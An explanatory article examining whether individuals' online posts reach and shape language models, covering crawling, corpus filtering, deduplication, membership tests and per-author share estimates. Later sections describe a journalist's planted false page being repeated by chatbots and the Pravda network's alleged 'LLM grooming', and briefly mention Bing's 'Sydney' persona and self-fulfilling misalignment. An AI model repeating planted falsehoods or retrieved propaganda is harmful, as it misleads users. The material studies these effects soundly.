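# The public-example hypothesis: does one person's conduct online shape future AI?

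## The claim and how a model learns from people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote mostly for one another. A model's developer gathers web pages, books, forum threads and computer code, trains the model to continue such text, and then trains it further to act as an assistant. The developer can also use ratings and conversations from the assistant's users to train later versions.

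The public-example hypothesis is the claim that a person's conduct online shapes the data and norms that future AI learns from. If it holds, a forum reply sets an example both for the people who read it and for an AI system that trains on it years later. The name is only a convenient label, since proponents speak of parenting machines or of writing for AI and don't all mean the same thing.

### From raising machines to writing for them

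Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's experimental lab, popularised the idea in his book *Scary Smart* (2021). He told the journalist Hugo Rifkind that it came to him while watching a room of robot arms. The arms had struggled for weeks to pick up children's toys. Then one of them lifted a yellow ball, the next day all of them could do it, and two days later they could pick up anything. He concluded that such machines are like children who learn very quickly, and that they have human behaviour to learn from.

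Gawdat's central example, which he describes in a 2021 podcast interview, The Doctor's Kitchen's *BONUS Episode “Scary Smart” Artificial Intelligence with Mo Gawdat*, is a tweet by Donald Trump that drew 30,000 mostly hateful replies. He argues that a machine processing the thread learns that the first replier dislikes the president, and also that humanity is rude. A few respectful replies would make it doubt the conclusion about humanity. He expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to pick out the 20 decent people in the thread as its real parents and disregard the rest.

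In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, Gawdat tells readers never to like or share content they know to be fake, to ignore what a feed recommends and search for what they want, and to post about good uses of AI. He later told a conference that AI amplifies human behaviour, including lying and manipulation, according to *Avertismentul unui fost director Google*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea.

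De Kai, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, bases his book *Raising AI* on the same comparison. The South China Morning Post gives its release date as 3 June 2025. In *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, he asks each reader to act as guardian and role model for AIs that "mimic and amplify our own behavior". Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* quotes him advising people to click more on stories from contrasting perspectives and other cultures, and to like or share reasoned, respectful discussion rather than insults or trolling. He told his Georgetown audience that future AIs will learn mainly from other AIs inside laboratories, so the people alive now are the last who can parent them.

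Much of this concerns recommendation systems rather than chatbots. Recommendation systems choose what YouTube or Instagram shows each user, and De Kai devotes a chapter of *Raising AI* to them. It tells the story of Caolan Robertson, a video maker hired by organisations such as InfoWars, who found that making controversial videos got YouTube's system to promote his work over duller, more balanced videos. Such systems learn quickly and directly from clicks, whereas a language model learns mainly from text, and clicks affect it only indirectly, if at all.

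The other two authors write about language models from the start. *You Should Write More Online*, a short 2024 piece by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that people who stop posting for fear of AI companies are keeping their own facts, values and preferences out of future models. Gwern says he would pay to have his website in training data, and he uploads heavily documented code so that later models will suit his way of working. He also thinks timing matters, because later systems will train partly on material that earlier systems generated, so text that is present at the start could influence everything after it.

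Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote about this in a Bloomberg column, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind* (17 January 2025), which other papers reprinted. The reprinted version, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, gives several reasons to write with AI readers in mind. One is to teach AIs things they don't know. Another is to influence their views. Cowen already used language models at least ten times as often as Google, and as others do the same, moving a model's view "even a smidgen" reaches everyone who asks it. He also suggests being nice to AIs, since they may have picked up the human habit of returning favours, though he labels this conjecture and the blogger Sean Goedecke rejects it. His last reason is a kind of intellectual immortality. An extract in *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution,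 describes how he began posting about unremarkable parts of his childhood so that future AIs could write a good biography of him.

### Four versions of the claim

These authors run together at least four ideas, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that models learn what people know. For example, someone explains on a forum that a certain dishwasher's error code means a blocked filter, and a later model gives that answer to someone else. Few chatbot users would doubt that this happens in general, but any particular post may not have made the difference. Gwern's documented code and Cowen's wish to teach fit this version.

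Another idea is that models adopt what people value, which requires more than knowledge. A model can explain the case against factory farming, including the objections, without giving animal suffering any extra weight when a user asks for a dinner menu. To show that an essay changed a model's values, researchers would have to find the change in conversations where nobody raised the subject.

Gawdat and De Kai mostly mean that models learn how to behave from how people behave. On this view, a model learns from the manner of a post, whatever its topic. If someone admits a mistake in a thread about tax law, a later model is supposed to become slightly more likely to admit mistakes about medicine. This requires the model to generalize from one setting to another. Comparing models to children makes that look easy, because children do it all the time.

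Finally, models may learn what AI is like from how people write about it and treat it. An assistant is a character that the training text has already described in novels, news reports and complaints about chatbots. Gwern mentions a mentor figure named "Gwern" that appears in some models' output, which another observer attributes to his sympathetic early writing about GPT-3. As a bad example, he cites "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot whose unsettling conversation with the reporter Kevin Roose became famous in 2023. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that text describing AI as dangerous makes models trained on it behave worse.

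In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander instead lists three aims: helping AIs learn what you know, persuading them of your beliefs, and giving them enough detail to simulate you. He has doubts about all three. Simulation is easy to mistake for influence. A model may learn enough about Cowen to imitate him on request and still express none of his opinions when it answers in its default voice.

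### How developers make a model, and where the public comes in

Developers of language models train a single network in several stages. The network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which the developers adjust a little at a time. Gawdat describes a different process in the podcast, in which a program builds thousands of bots, tests them and destroys the failures.

Developers first collect text to train the model on. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and copy the pages they reach, and developers add books, code and archives that they license. The resulting body of text, called the corpus, is measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word. Anything on an open page can enter the corpus, including a comment, a recipe or a Wikipedia edit. Gwern's first piece of advice in *Writing for LLMs So They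 Listen*, a 2024 essay labelled as speculation in its subtitle, is about availability. He writes that posts behind a Facebook or Twitter login mostly stay out, as do pages on sites that bar AI crawlers. A like is not text, so it normally leaves nothing in the corpus, unless a developer uses vote counts to decide which pages to keep.

Developers then filter out much of the collected text, including spam, near-copies and text that an automatic scorer rates as poor or abusive. They also decide how often training repeats each kind of source, and Gwern notes that they commonly give extra weight to Wikipedia and research papers. A member of the public can do little about these choices except write something original and legible. Filtering complicates the hypothesis because it may discard both the insults that Gawdat worries about, as abuse, and the kindly platitudes meant to offset them, as duplicates.

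Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training proper, in which the model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains this forum reply:

"Hold the reset button for ten seconds, you idiot, it's on page four."

The model learns to predict the sentence one token at a time. At each position, it receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "Hold the reset button for", the candidates include "ten", "five" and "thirty". If many pages about that router give the time as ten seconds, predicting the token correctly means having learned a fact about the router. After "ten seconds, you", the candidates include "should", "will" and "idiot", and predicting correctly means having learned something about how people on this forum talk.

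Training scores each guess with a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In an invented example, if the next token was "idiot" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, the loss would be 1.61, using natural logarithms. The training procedure calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly. If this raised the probability to 0.21, the loss would fall to 1.56. Training repeats this at every position in the corpus and ends with parameters that give a low average loss.

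The probability the model adjusts is always conditional on the text that came before, so learning from a rude comment need not make the model ruder in general. "Idiot" is a good guess in a thread where people have traded insults for a page, but a terrible one on the manufacturer's help page. If the model gave it 0.20 there too, it would have less probability left for other words, and its loss would rise on every help page in the corpus. A good predictor therefore has to learn where rudeness occurs as well as what it sounds like. Gwern makes the same point about fiction. Models train on the Harry Potter novels but never advise anyone who is late for work to travel by the Floo Network, the books' magical transport by fireplace, because they have learned that what the novels say about it is true only within the stories.

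Despite this, the hypothesis could still hold, for two reasons. First, when the preceding text gives few clues, the model relies on how common each manner is in the corpus, so the proportions still matter. Second, a calm answer to the insult ("No need for that. Ten seconds, then wait for the light") also goes into the corpus, giving the model another example of how a person can respond to abuse.

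Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining in which the model continues to predict tokens, but from selected, higher-quality text. Developers might select a clear tutorial or a careful encyclopedia article, but are unlikely to select a forum quarrel. They can also add synthetic documents, which are training texts that a model writes to a developer's or researcher's instructions. De Kai's warning about the last generation of parents is based on the expectation that synthetic documents will crowd out human writing.

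Pretraining and midtraining produce a base model, which has no settled character of its own and can continue a sermon or a flame war equally well. Given the opening of a conversation with an AI assistant, it predicts some mix of helpful, evasive and sinister replies, based on what it learned to associate with such assistants from its training text. That mix of good and bad behaviour is the alignment prior for the assistant character. If writing about AI influences AI, it most likely does so by changing this prior.

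Post-training covers the later stages, in which the developer trains the model to behave as a particular assistant. The model first trains on examples of good answers. It then produces its own answers, which people or another program score. These scores, called a reward signal, are used to make some kinds of answer more frequent and others rarer. On The Doctor's Kitchen, Gawdat recalls a simple, related method from his early days at Google. Staff approved or rejected advertisements by hand, and a program learned from the pattern of their decisions a standard that nobody had written down. Within months, as he remembers it, machines were approving 96% of the ads.

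Members of the public contribute to post-training when they press a thumbs-up button or leave on a setting that lets the company train on their chats. But the developer chooses which of these signals to use and what sort of assistant to aim for. For that reason, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critical review of De Kai's book, calls training engineers the early parents. It compares research scientists to evolution because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. On this account, the public is more like the neighbourhood where the child grows up. Whether the public's influence is still visible after post-training depends on how thoroughly that stage overrides what the model learned before.

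After release, the model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Many assistants add retrieval, which looks up pages when a user asks a question and adds their text to the model's input. A page published yesterday can therefore shape an answer today, but stops doing so when its owner takes it down. Retrieval probably accounts for part of the influence Cowen hopes for. Because of retrieval, a chatbot's citation of a recent post doesn't show whether the post entered any training data.

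Courtesy inside a conversation has a similarly limited effect. Gawdat thanks Otter, a transcription program, at the end of every dictation. Polite words can affect a chatbot's next reply, since the reply depends on the preceding text. They can affect a future model only if the company keeps the conversation and trains on it.

### One person and everybody

Gawdat says he skips irrelevant ads and refuses to click on videos he doesn't want, but concedes that "none of that makes any difference to the bigger picture" because he is in a minority. He thinks the machines would change if everyone did the same.

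He has named two different quantities. Both apply to any measurable feature of a model, such as how often it insults a user who has made a mistake. One person's marginal influence is the difference in that figure between a model trained on everyone's contributions and one trained on the same contributions minus that person's. Collective influence is the difference there would be if a large group changed its contributions together. It can be large even when each member's marginal influence is too small to detect, so proof that human text in bulk shapes a model's manners would be little evidence of whether your next comment matters.

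On the podcast he tries to close the gap with a story about a well that costs $100. With $99 the village has no water, so the last dollar decides whether it gets any. It is much less clear that a training corpus has a threshold like this. If the model learns manners in proportion to how often they appear in its data, then 20 respectful replies among 30,000 amount to about 0.07% of the thread, well short of the 1% he mentions elsewhere in the same answer, and one more respectful reply adds roughly 0.003 percentage points. He expects the machine to single out the 20, but that requires some mechanism that weights good conduct above common conduct. Next-token prediction has none. Filtering and post-training can supply one, but then the developer chooses whose conduct the model learns from.

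Some pages matter more than the average, though. If only one person has written something down, removing that page removes the knowledge. Gwern guesses that his essay on how to write for language models makes up a nontrivial share of everything online on that exact subject, which is believable. So marginal influence should be greatest for rare knowledge and smallest for common manners. That weakens the parenting version of the claim, in which people are supposed to set an example of good manners.

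Recommendation systems are an exception because one person's clicks make up most of the evidence about that person. Gawdat once watched about ten videos of rock guitarists on Instagram and liked three, all of which happened to show women. Those few clicks soon filled his feed with women playing rock solos, but they changed only what he saw.

Rifkind, the journalist who interviewed Gawdat, questioned the collective version of the hypothesis. He asked why several billion people should be easier to change than the few thousand advertisers and technology executives Gawdat had already given up on. Gawdat replied that it wasn't easier, but that it was the only way. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an American Scholar essay on Cowen and Gwern, answers with a comparison to voting. People vote without expecting to decide the election, because they think it right to register a wish. That may be a good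 reason to behave well online, but it differs from the one the hypothesis offers, since it would hold even if no model ever trained on the result.

### Five questions for a judge of the claim

Whether one person's conduct shapes future AI depends on a series of factual conditions, and most versions of the claim fail if even one of the early conditions isn't met.

A model cannot learn from a post through training if no crawler can reach the post or a filter removes it, however admirable it is.

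Once a person's writing is in a model's training data, its influence will depend on whether it is a comment that resembles a million others or the only written account of something.

Training on text about people's conduct may change what a model knows without changing its values. A model that has learned to describe patience, or to imitate a patient person on request, may be no more patient with its own users. The test of whether its values have changed is how it behaves in situations unlike those in its training text.

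To last, the change has to survive post-training and then the arrival of a new model. The American Scholar's essay describes two possible long-run outcomes. Ideas that enter the data now might grow stronger with each generation of models, as Gwern suspects. Or later systems might rely less and less on what people wrote, which would leave people with what the alignment researcher Adam Scholl calls in the essay a "rather uninspiring amount of influence".

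A courteous reply may also change how other people in the thread write, and their posts go into the corpus too. A person whose own words have almost no weight in training could still influence the model this way, provided that people online copy good behaviour as well as bad.

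## Finding out whether a post reaches a model

Suppose the person who traced the dishwasher's error code to a blocked filter explains it in a Reddit comment, a post on a personal blog, and a public post on X or Facebook. Anyone can read all three, but they reach AI developers by different routes, and some developers never receive them.

### How developers collect posts

The blog post has the simplest route to a model. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that anyone can download. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, and 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. This is still only part of the web, and Common Crawl prioritizes pages by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a page is to the well-linked core of the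 web. A blog that nobody links to may therefore go uncrawled for a long time, and a link from an established site probably helps more than anything in the post itself.

The blog can also block crawlers with robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers should keep out of which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, complies. In a sample of 4,242 robots.txt files from 28 September 2026, 430 rules block CCBot and 165 allow it, according to TechnologyChecker, a vendor's site that relays figures from the internet company Cloudflare. Owners also block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, more often than they allow it, but they allow OpenAI's search crawler slightly more often than they block it. So some sites let ChatGPT look up their pages while asking OpenAI not to train on them. A hosting company may have written a blog's robots.txt, so the file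 is worth checking even if the blogger has never opened it.

A new rule in robots.txt doesn't delete the copies in earlier crawls. Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions an Opt-Out Registry launched in 2025 and work on AIPREF, a proposed standard that would let owners state how others may use their content.

A comment on a small independent forum can reach a model the same way the blog post can. Reddit, however, bars most crawlers and sells access instead, and Google and OpenAI have both had licences since 2024. A new Reddit comment's chance of reaching a given developer therefore depends largely on whether that developer has a contract with Reddit. Older comments are easier to obtain because researchers copied Reddit in bulk before it restricted access.

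Posts on the largest social networks mostly stay with the network's owner. X's terms let the company train AI models on what users post, and Meta trains its models on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. Axios' *How we all became AI's brain donors* (2023) reports a Washington Post analysis of one widely used corpus, which found no posts from Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, but more than half a million personal blogs, making up 3.8% of the tokens. The dishwasher post on X may well reach the developer of Grok, X's chatbot, but other developers would probably see it only if someone quoted it on an open page.

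Even if a crawler collects a post immediately, months pass before a model trained on it is released. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (April 2026) describes a model trained on web pages collected up to October 2025. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose main web data ended in December 2024. On those schedules, a post written in October 2026 would first affect a released model between spring and autumn 2027. If a chatbot can describe the post sooner, it has almost certainly looked it up.

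### What the filters remove

Developers discard most of what they collect, and the teams that build open corpora publish their rules for doing so.

Dataset builders usually sort pages by language early on. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, kept a page only if a classifier gave it a score of at least 0.65 for being English. This filter would have excluded a German version of the blog post from their corpus, FineWeb.

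Rules about length and layout remove fragments and junk. A traditional rule deletes pages of 50 words or fewer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, lowered the limit to 25 words and relaxed or dropped seven other rules because they found that the old settings deleted useful technical pages. Their rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, whereas the old ones would have kept 12.7 billion. The same page can pass one developer's rules and fail another's.

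A crawler normally saves a forum thread as one document, so the dishwasher comment passes or fails these tests with the rest of the thread. A one-line reply can therefore survive a length rule that would delete it on its own. But some rules apply to each line separately. C4, an older corpus, dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens in their test. Such a rule would delete a comment with no closing punctuation but keep the rest of the thread.

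Developers next remove copies. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. The chance that two pages match on any given number equals their similarity, s, which is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. The program puts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in any group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% for pages with a similarity of 0.75 and 5% for a similarity of 0.5. If someone pastes the same explanation into five blogs, probably only one copy will remain in a crawl's data, but five different explanations could all get in.

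The Olmo 3 team removed copies more aggressively. It removed exact duplicates, which made up 67% of the documents that had passed its earlier rules, and near-duplicates, which made up 23% of the rest. It then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 English words, leaving at least one copy of each. "Thanks, that worked" is far too short for this step to catch, so everyday politeness mostly survives the removal of duplicates if the thread around it is original.

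Filters for abusive language can remove very little. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a model trained mainly for German, reports that its profanity filter removed 33,421 of the 3.68 million documents that reached it from one crawl, or 0.9%, though earlier filters may already have caught some of the abuse. C4 was much stricter and discarded any page containing a word from a "bad words" list. In CuraWeb, an automatic quality filter removed pages from online communities at well above the average rate. It removed them mostly for faults of form, such as garbled text and broken sentences, rather than for opinions or factual errors, so a grammatical insult may be more likely to get through than a kind reply full of typing errors.

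The most selective filter is often a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the DCLM-Baseline corpus from only the top 10% of the documents that reached their classifier, after finding that cut-offs of 15% and 20% gave worse models. Penedo and colleagues used a classifier that scored pages for educational value to make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb.

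| Corpus | Before filtering | After filtering | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, 2024 | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 2024 | 15 trillion tokens, already filtered once | 1.3 trillion | 8.7% |
| Web pages in *Olmo 3*, 2025 | 252.6 billion documents | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |
| CuraWeb, 2026, before final sampling | 184.9 billion documents | 6.4 billion | 3.5% |
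| German text in *From Data to Device*, one crawl | 2.3 billion documents | 1.9 million | 0.08% |

These percentages understate the blog post's chances. The starting totals include spam, and most also include pages in other languages and repeated captures of the same page. In the German example, fewer than 1% of the starting documents were in German, and about one in ten of those were kept.

CuraWeb's counts allow a better estimate for an original English page. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion documents, and 23.2 billion of them (56%) passed the checks on address, layout and writing quality. Removing near-duplicates then cut the total to 6.4 billion, but that step is unlikely to affect a page with no near-duplicates. Olmo 3's final training mix used about a third of the documents left after duplicates were removed. A readable English post that a crawler has found therefore has somewhere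 between a one in ten and a one in two chance of getting through, depending on the developer. That range applies to average pages, and clear writing should improve the odds.

### Readers' votes as a filter

Votes can influence which pages enter a training corpus. In 2019, OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, Reddit's score of upvotes minus downvotes. A single upvote could therefore bring a page into the corpus by raising a post from two karma to three. Gawdat's story of the village well requires this kind of threshold.

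Later developers used votes less directly. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on those upvoted pages together with books and Wikipedia, then used it to filter Common Crawl. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an early open corpus, used a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus as its example of good text and kept about 24% of the crawled pages it scored.

DCLM's classifier also learned from Reddit. Half of its roughly 400,000 training examples were ordinary web pages. The other half mixed model-written instructions and answers with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes these posts as questions paired with their highest-karma answers. The Olmo 3 team also used the forum for good examples and added real conversations between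 people and chatbots.

Reddit voters helped set a standard that developers later applied to billions of pages the voters had never seen. Readers who rewarded patient explanations may have made such explanations more common in training data than they are on the web. This is encouraging evidence for the public-example hypothesis as it applies to collective influence. It is weaker evidence for the influence of an upvote given today, because the Olmo 3 team took its examples from a Reddit dataset published in 2019. Each vote also affected only one example among a great many.

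The standard is also narrow. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a DCLM-style classifier gave a 0% chance of being good and found many of them well written and informative. The classifier seemed to have learned to reject news articles and other text that wasn't in question-and-answer form. The blogger would do better to open with "Why does my dishwasher show this code?" than with a story about how the fault ruined their Sunday.

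Developers can count other kinds of approval. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the code used to train OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, came only from projects with at least two stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. A page's score can also affect how often it appears in the training data. In one example from the Olmo 3 report, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

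### When another model rewrites the post

Some posts enter training only as source material for other documents. For Olmo 3's midtraining, the developers chose Reddit forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. The final midtraining mix contained about 101 million of these question documents, or 5.9% of its tokens.

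If our commenter had explained a point of chemistry on one of those forums, rewriting could have turned the fact into a quiz question and removed the patience or sarcasm of the explanation. This kind of rewriting supports the claim that models learn what people know, but it prevents them from learning how people behave from the post. It is also common, and sources that the Olmo 3 team labels synthetic supplied more than half of the tokens in its midtraining mix.

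Models also write a growing part of the web. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated from a Common Crawl sample in 2025 that AI was producing about half of new English-language articles. The estimate depends on an imperfect AI detector and covers only articles, not the whole web. De Kai's prediction about AIs learning from other AIs is already partly true of midtraining, but large pretraining corpora still include many pages written before chatbots existed.

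### Checking whether the post is there

An author can start by looking up the post's address in the index that Common Crawl publishes with its crawls. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts a copy of the index that people can search by website, page address and date. The index also gives the position of each page's text in the archive, so the author can check that the crawler saved the post and not just a menu or an error message. A page missing from one month's crawl may appear in another, so it's worth checking several.

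A match in the index shows only that developers could have downloaded the page. To find out whether the page survived filtering, the author needs to search a published corpus. Infini-gram, a search tool from 2024, counts how often a phrase of any length occurs in several open corpora. A distinctive phrase of eight or ten words works best, and it's sensible to try two or three such phrases, since a small change in punctuation can hide a match. A phrase search won't find a Reddit comment that a model has rewritten as a quiz question.

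OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, highlights passages in an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It then displays the documents containing them. A match shows that the model trained on those words, but not that any particular document produced the answer, since the same phrase may appear in hundreds of others.

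Nobody outside the companies can search the training data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a post. Li, Fang and colleagues noted that even some models anyone can download, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma, come without their training data. Finding the post in Common Crawl doesn't show that OpenAI used it. Its absence doesn't rule that out either, because OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers.

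Researchers use membership inference to infer whether a model trained on a text, by testing whether it predicts the text unusually well. But a text can also be easy to predict because it is old, conventional or widely quoted. *OLMo-Detect* is a benchmark for these tests that tries to control for such factors. It uses OLMo 2 because that model's training corpus is public, so researchers can check the results. They have no comparable way to check results for ChatGPT.

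### Has the chatbot learned the post or looked it up?

It is tempting to skip all this and simply ask a chatbot about the dishwasher, but retrieval alone could produce the right answer.

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a page on a little-visited website can be enough for AI systems to retrieve and repeat a claim. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain published a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs on his own site and put himself first, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact. Pretraining takes far longer than that, so the systems must have found the page by searching.

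Germain's one page had been enough to get him named when no others covered the subject. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival page that ranked her first, but the chatbot she was trying to influence kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false.

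An author can test whether a model has learned a post by asking about it when the model can't search. In a chatbot app, this means turning off web search and memory, then asking in a new conversation. If the answer disappears, the chatbot was probably looking it up. Running a downloaded open model on a computer with no internet connection is a more reliable test. The author can also edit the page. If the blog changes from "blocked filter" to "blocked pump" and the chatbot's answer makes the same change a day later, retrieval is the obvious explanation.

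A correct answer with search off still doesn't prove that the model learned from this post. It might have guessed, or trained on the manufacturer's manual. The author can guard against both by planting a detail that nobody could infer. For example, she could draw ten random four-digit numbers, include one in the post as her machine's serial number, and keep the other nine private. A year or two later, she could repeatedly ask a new model which of the ten belongs to the machine in her post, with search off and the order shuffled each time. A model that hadn't trained on the post or a copy of it would pick the published number about one time in ten. Picking it far more often would be good evidence that it had. A rate near one in ten would prove very little, because models don't memorize most of what they train on.

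### The Pravda dispute

The same distinction matters in an argument about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that hardly anyone reads. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, which the same people wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the tactic "LLM grooming" and describes it as corrupting language models from within.

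According to The Decoder, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. It concluded that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. Working from Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim but flagged it as disinformation.

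They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The pattern of citations fits this explanation. Each prompt produced 32 answers. Three prompts concerned well-known claims that major outlets had already debunked, and none of their 96 answers cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower prompts, five adapted from NewsGuard and five written to match details found only in Pravda stories. An informal retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) also found little sign of the network in chatbots' answers that November.

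The data-void explanation is better supported, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?* does not rule out grooming. If training on Pravda pages had changed the models, the change would also be easiest to see on obscure subjects, where there is little competing text. A propaganda network can also look for data voids and fill them on purpose. Lawfare treats voids and deliberate manipulation as separate causes that can both apply.

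Neither side has shown any change in the models themselves. Both tested chatbots that could search the web, so a citation of a Pravda page is evidence that the chatbot retrieved it. To show that the network had altered a model, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search off, and ideally compare the model with one trained on the same corpus without the Pravda pages. Until someone does that, the dispute is mostly about search results, and we can't use it to determine whether flooding the web with text changes what a model learns.

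## Estimating how much one person's writing weighs

Suppose a blogger writes 1,000 words a day for ten years, all on open pages that crawlers can reach. That is about 3.65 million words, the length of 36 long novels, or roughly 4.9 million tokens at three quarters of a word per token. Few people write that much, so this is a generous estimate for one person.

### The blogger's share of the training text

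The simplest measure of the blogger's weight is a share of everything the model trains on:

share = (tokens written × chance of surviving the filters × repetitions) ÷ corpus size

Repetitions are the average number of times training passes over each surviving text. The corpus size has to count repeats the same way.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). If everything the blogger wrote survived and training used it once, it would make up about one part in three million of those tokens. If one text in ten survived, the low end of the range estimated earlier for readable English pages, it would make up one part in 31 million.

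Newer open models train on more text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. Xiaomi, the phone maker, reports 27 trillion in the model card *MiMo V2.5 Pro* and about 48 trillion in *MiMo V2.5*. MiMo V2.5 also handles images, video and audio, so some of its tokens may not be text.

| Model and training tokens | Share if everything survives | Share if one text in ten survives |
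|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 15 trillion | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 31 million |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 27 trillion | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 55 million |
| DeepSeek-V4, 32 trillion | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 66 million |
| MiMo-V2.5, 48 trillion | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 99 million |

Repetition can raise these figures. If DeepSeek repeated the whole blog seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best-scoring pages in one example, the blog's share would rise to about one in 940,000. The Decoder points out that DeepSeek doesn't name its datasets, so nobody outside the company can check whether it did. A single 100-word comment is about one part in 240 billion.

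### Why a small share can still matter

The blogger's tiny share of all training text is the wrong measure of their influence, because a chatbot's answer about a dishwasher depends mostly on texts about dishwashers. If only five pages explain a certain error code, the blogger's page is a fifth of the evidence, however much text the training data contains on other subjects.

Scott Alexander may be in this position on some subjects. He says in Astral Codex Ten that when he asks GPT about a question that interests him, it sometimes refers him to one of his own old posts. GPT may be finding those posts by search rather than recalling them from training, but the referrals still suggest that few other people have written about those questions.

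Models learn poorly from text that rarely appears in their training data. In an experiment in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, varied the number of exposures, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Below that plateau, it grew roughly as b × log n, where n is the number of exposures and b is a constant, so one more exposure adds about b/n. The eleventh mention of a fact would therefore add nearly ten times as much as the 101st.

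So a text on a neglected subject has the most influence per word, but one text may be far too little for the model to learn anything from. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a similar problem when researchers continue training a finished model on updated facts. The models made small, short-lived gains on rarely mentioned names and never learned some of them. *LMEnt* (2025) is a little more encouraging, because its models learned some facts that had only one to ten mentions, though they forgot some that had more than a thousand. Frequency strongly predicts recall, as *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found, but chance may play a part.

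The size of the corpus also affects how well a model memorizes a text, even when no other text competes with it. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some up to 256 times. Models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. They could also forget text that appeared only early in training, so a post may have more influence if it appears late in training.

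A distinctive name or phrase, such as a coined term, should also give a person's writing more weight, because few other people have written in the contexts where it appears. A patient reply from an anonymous account lacks this advantage, because whatever a model learns from it has to show up in contexts that millions of other people have also written in.

### Influence functions

Researchers cannot feasibly retrain a large model to measure each document's marginal influence, so they estimate it with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

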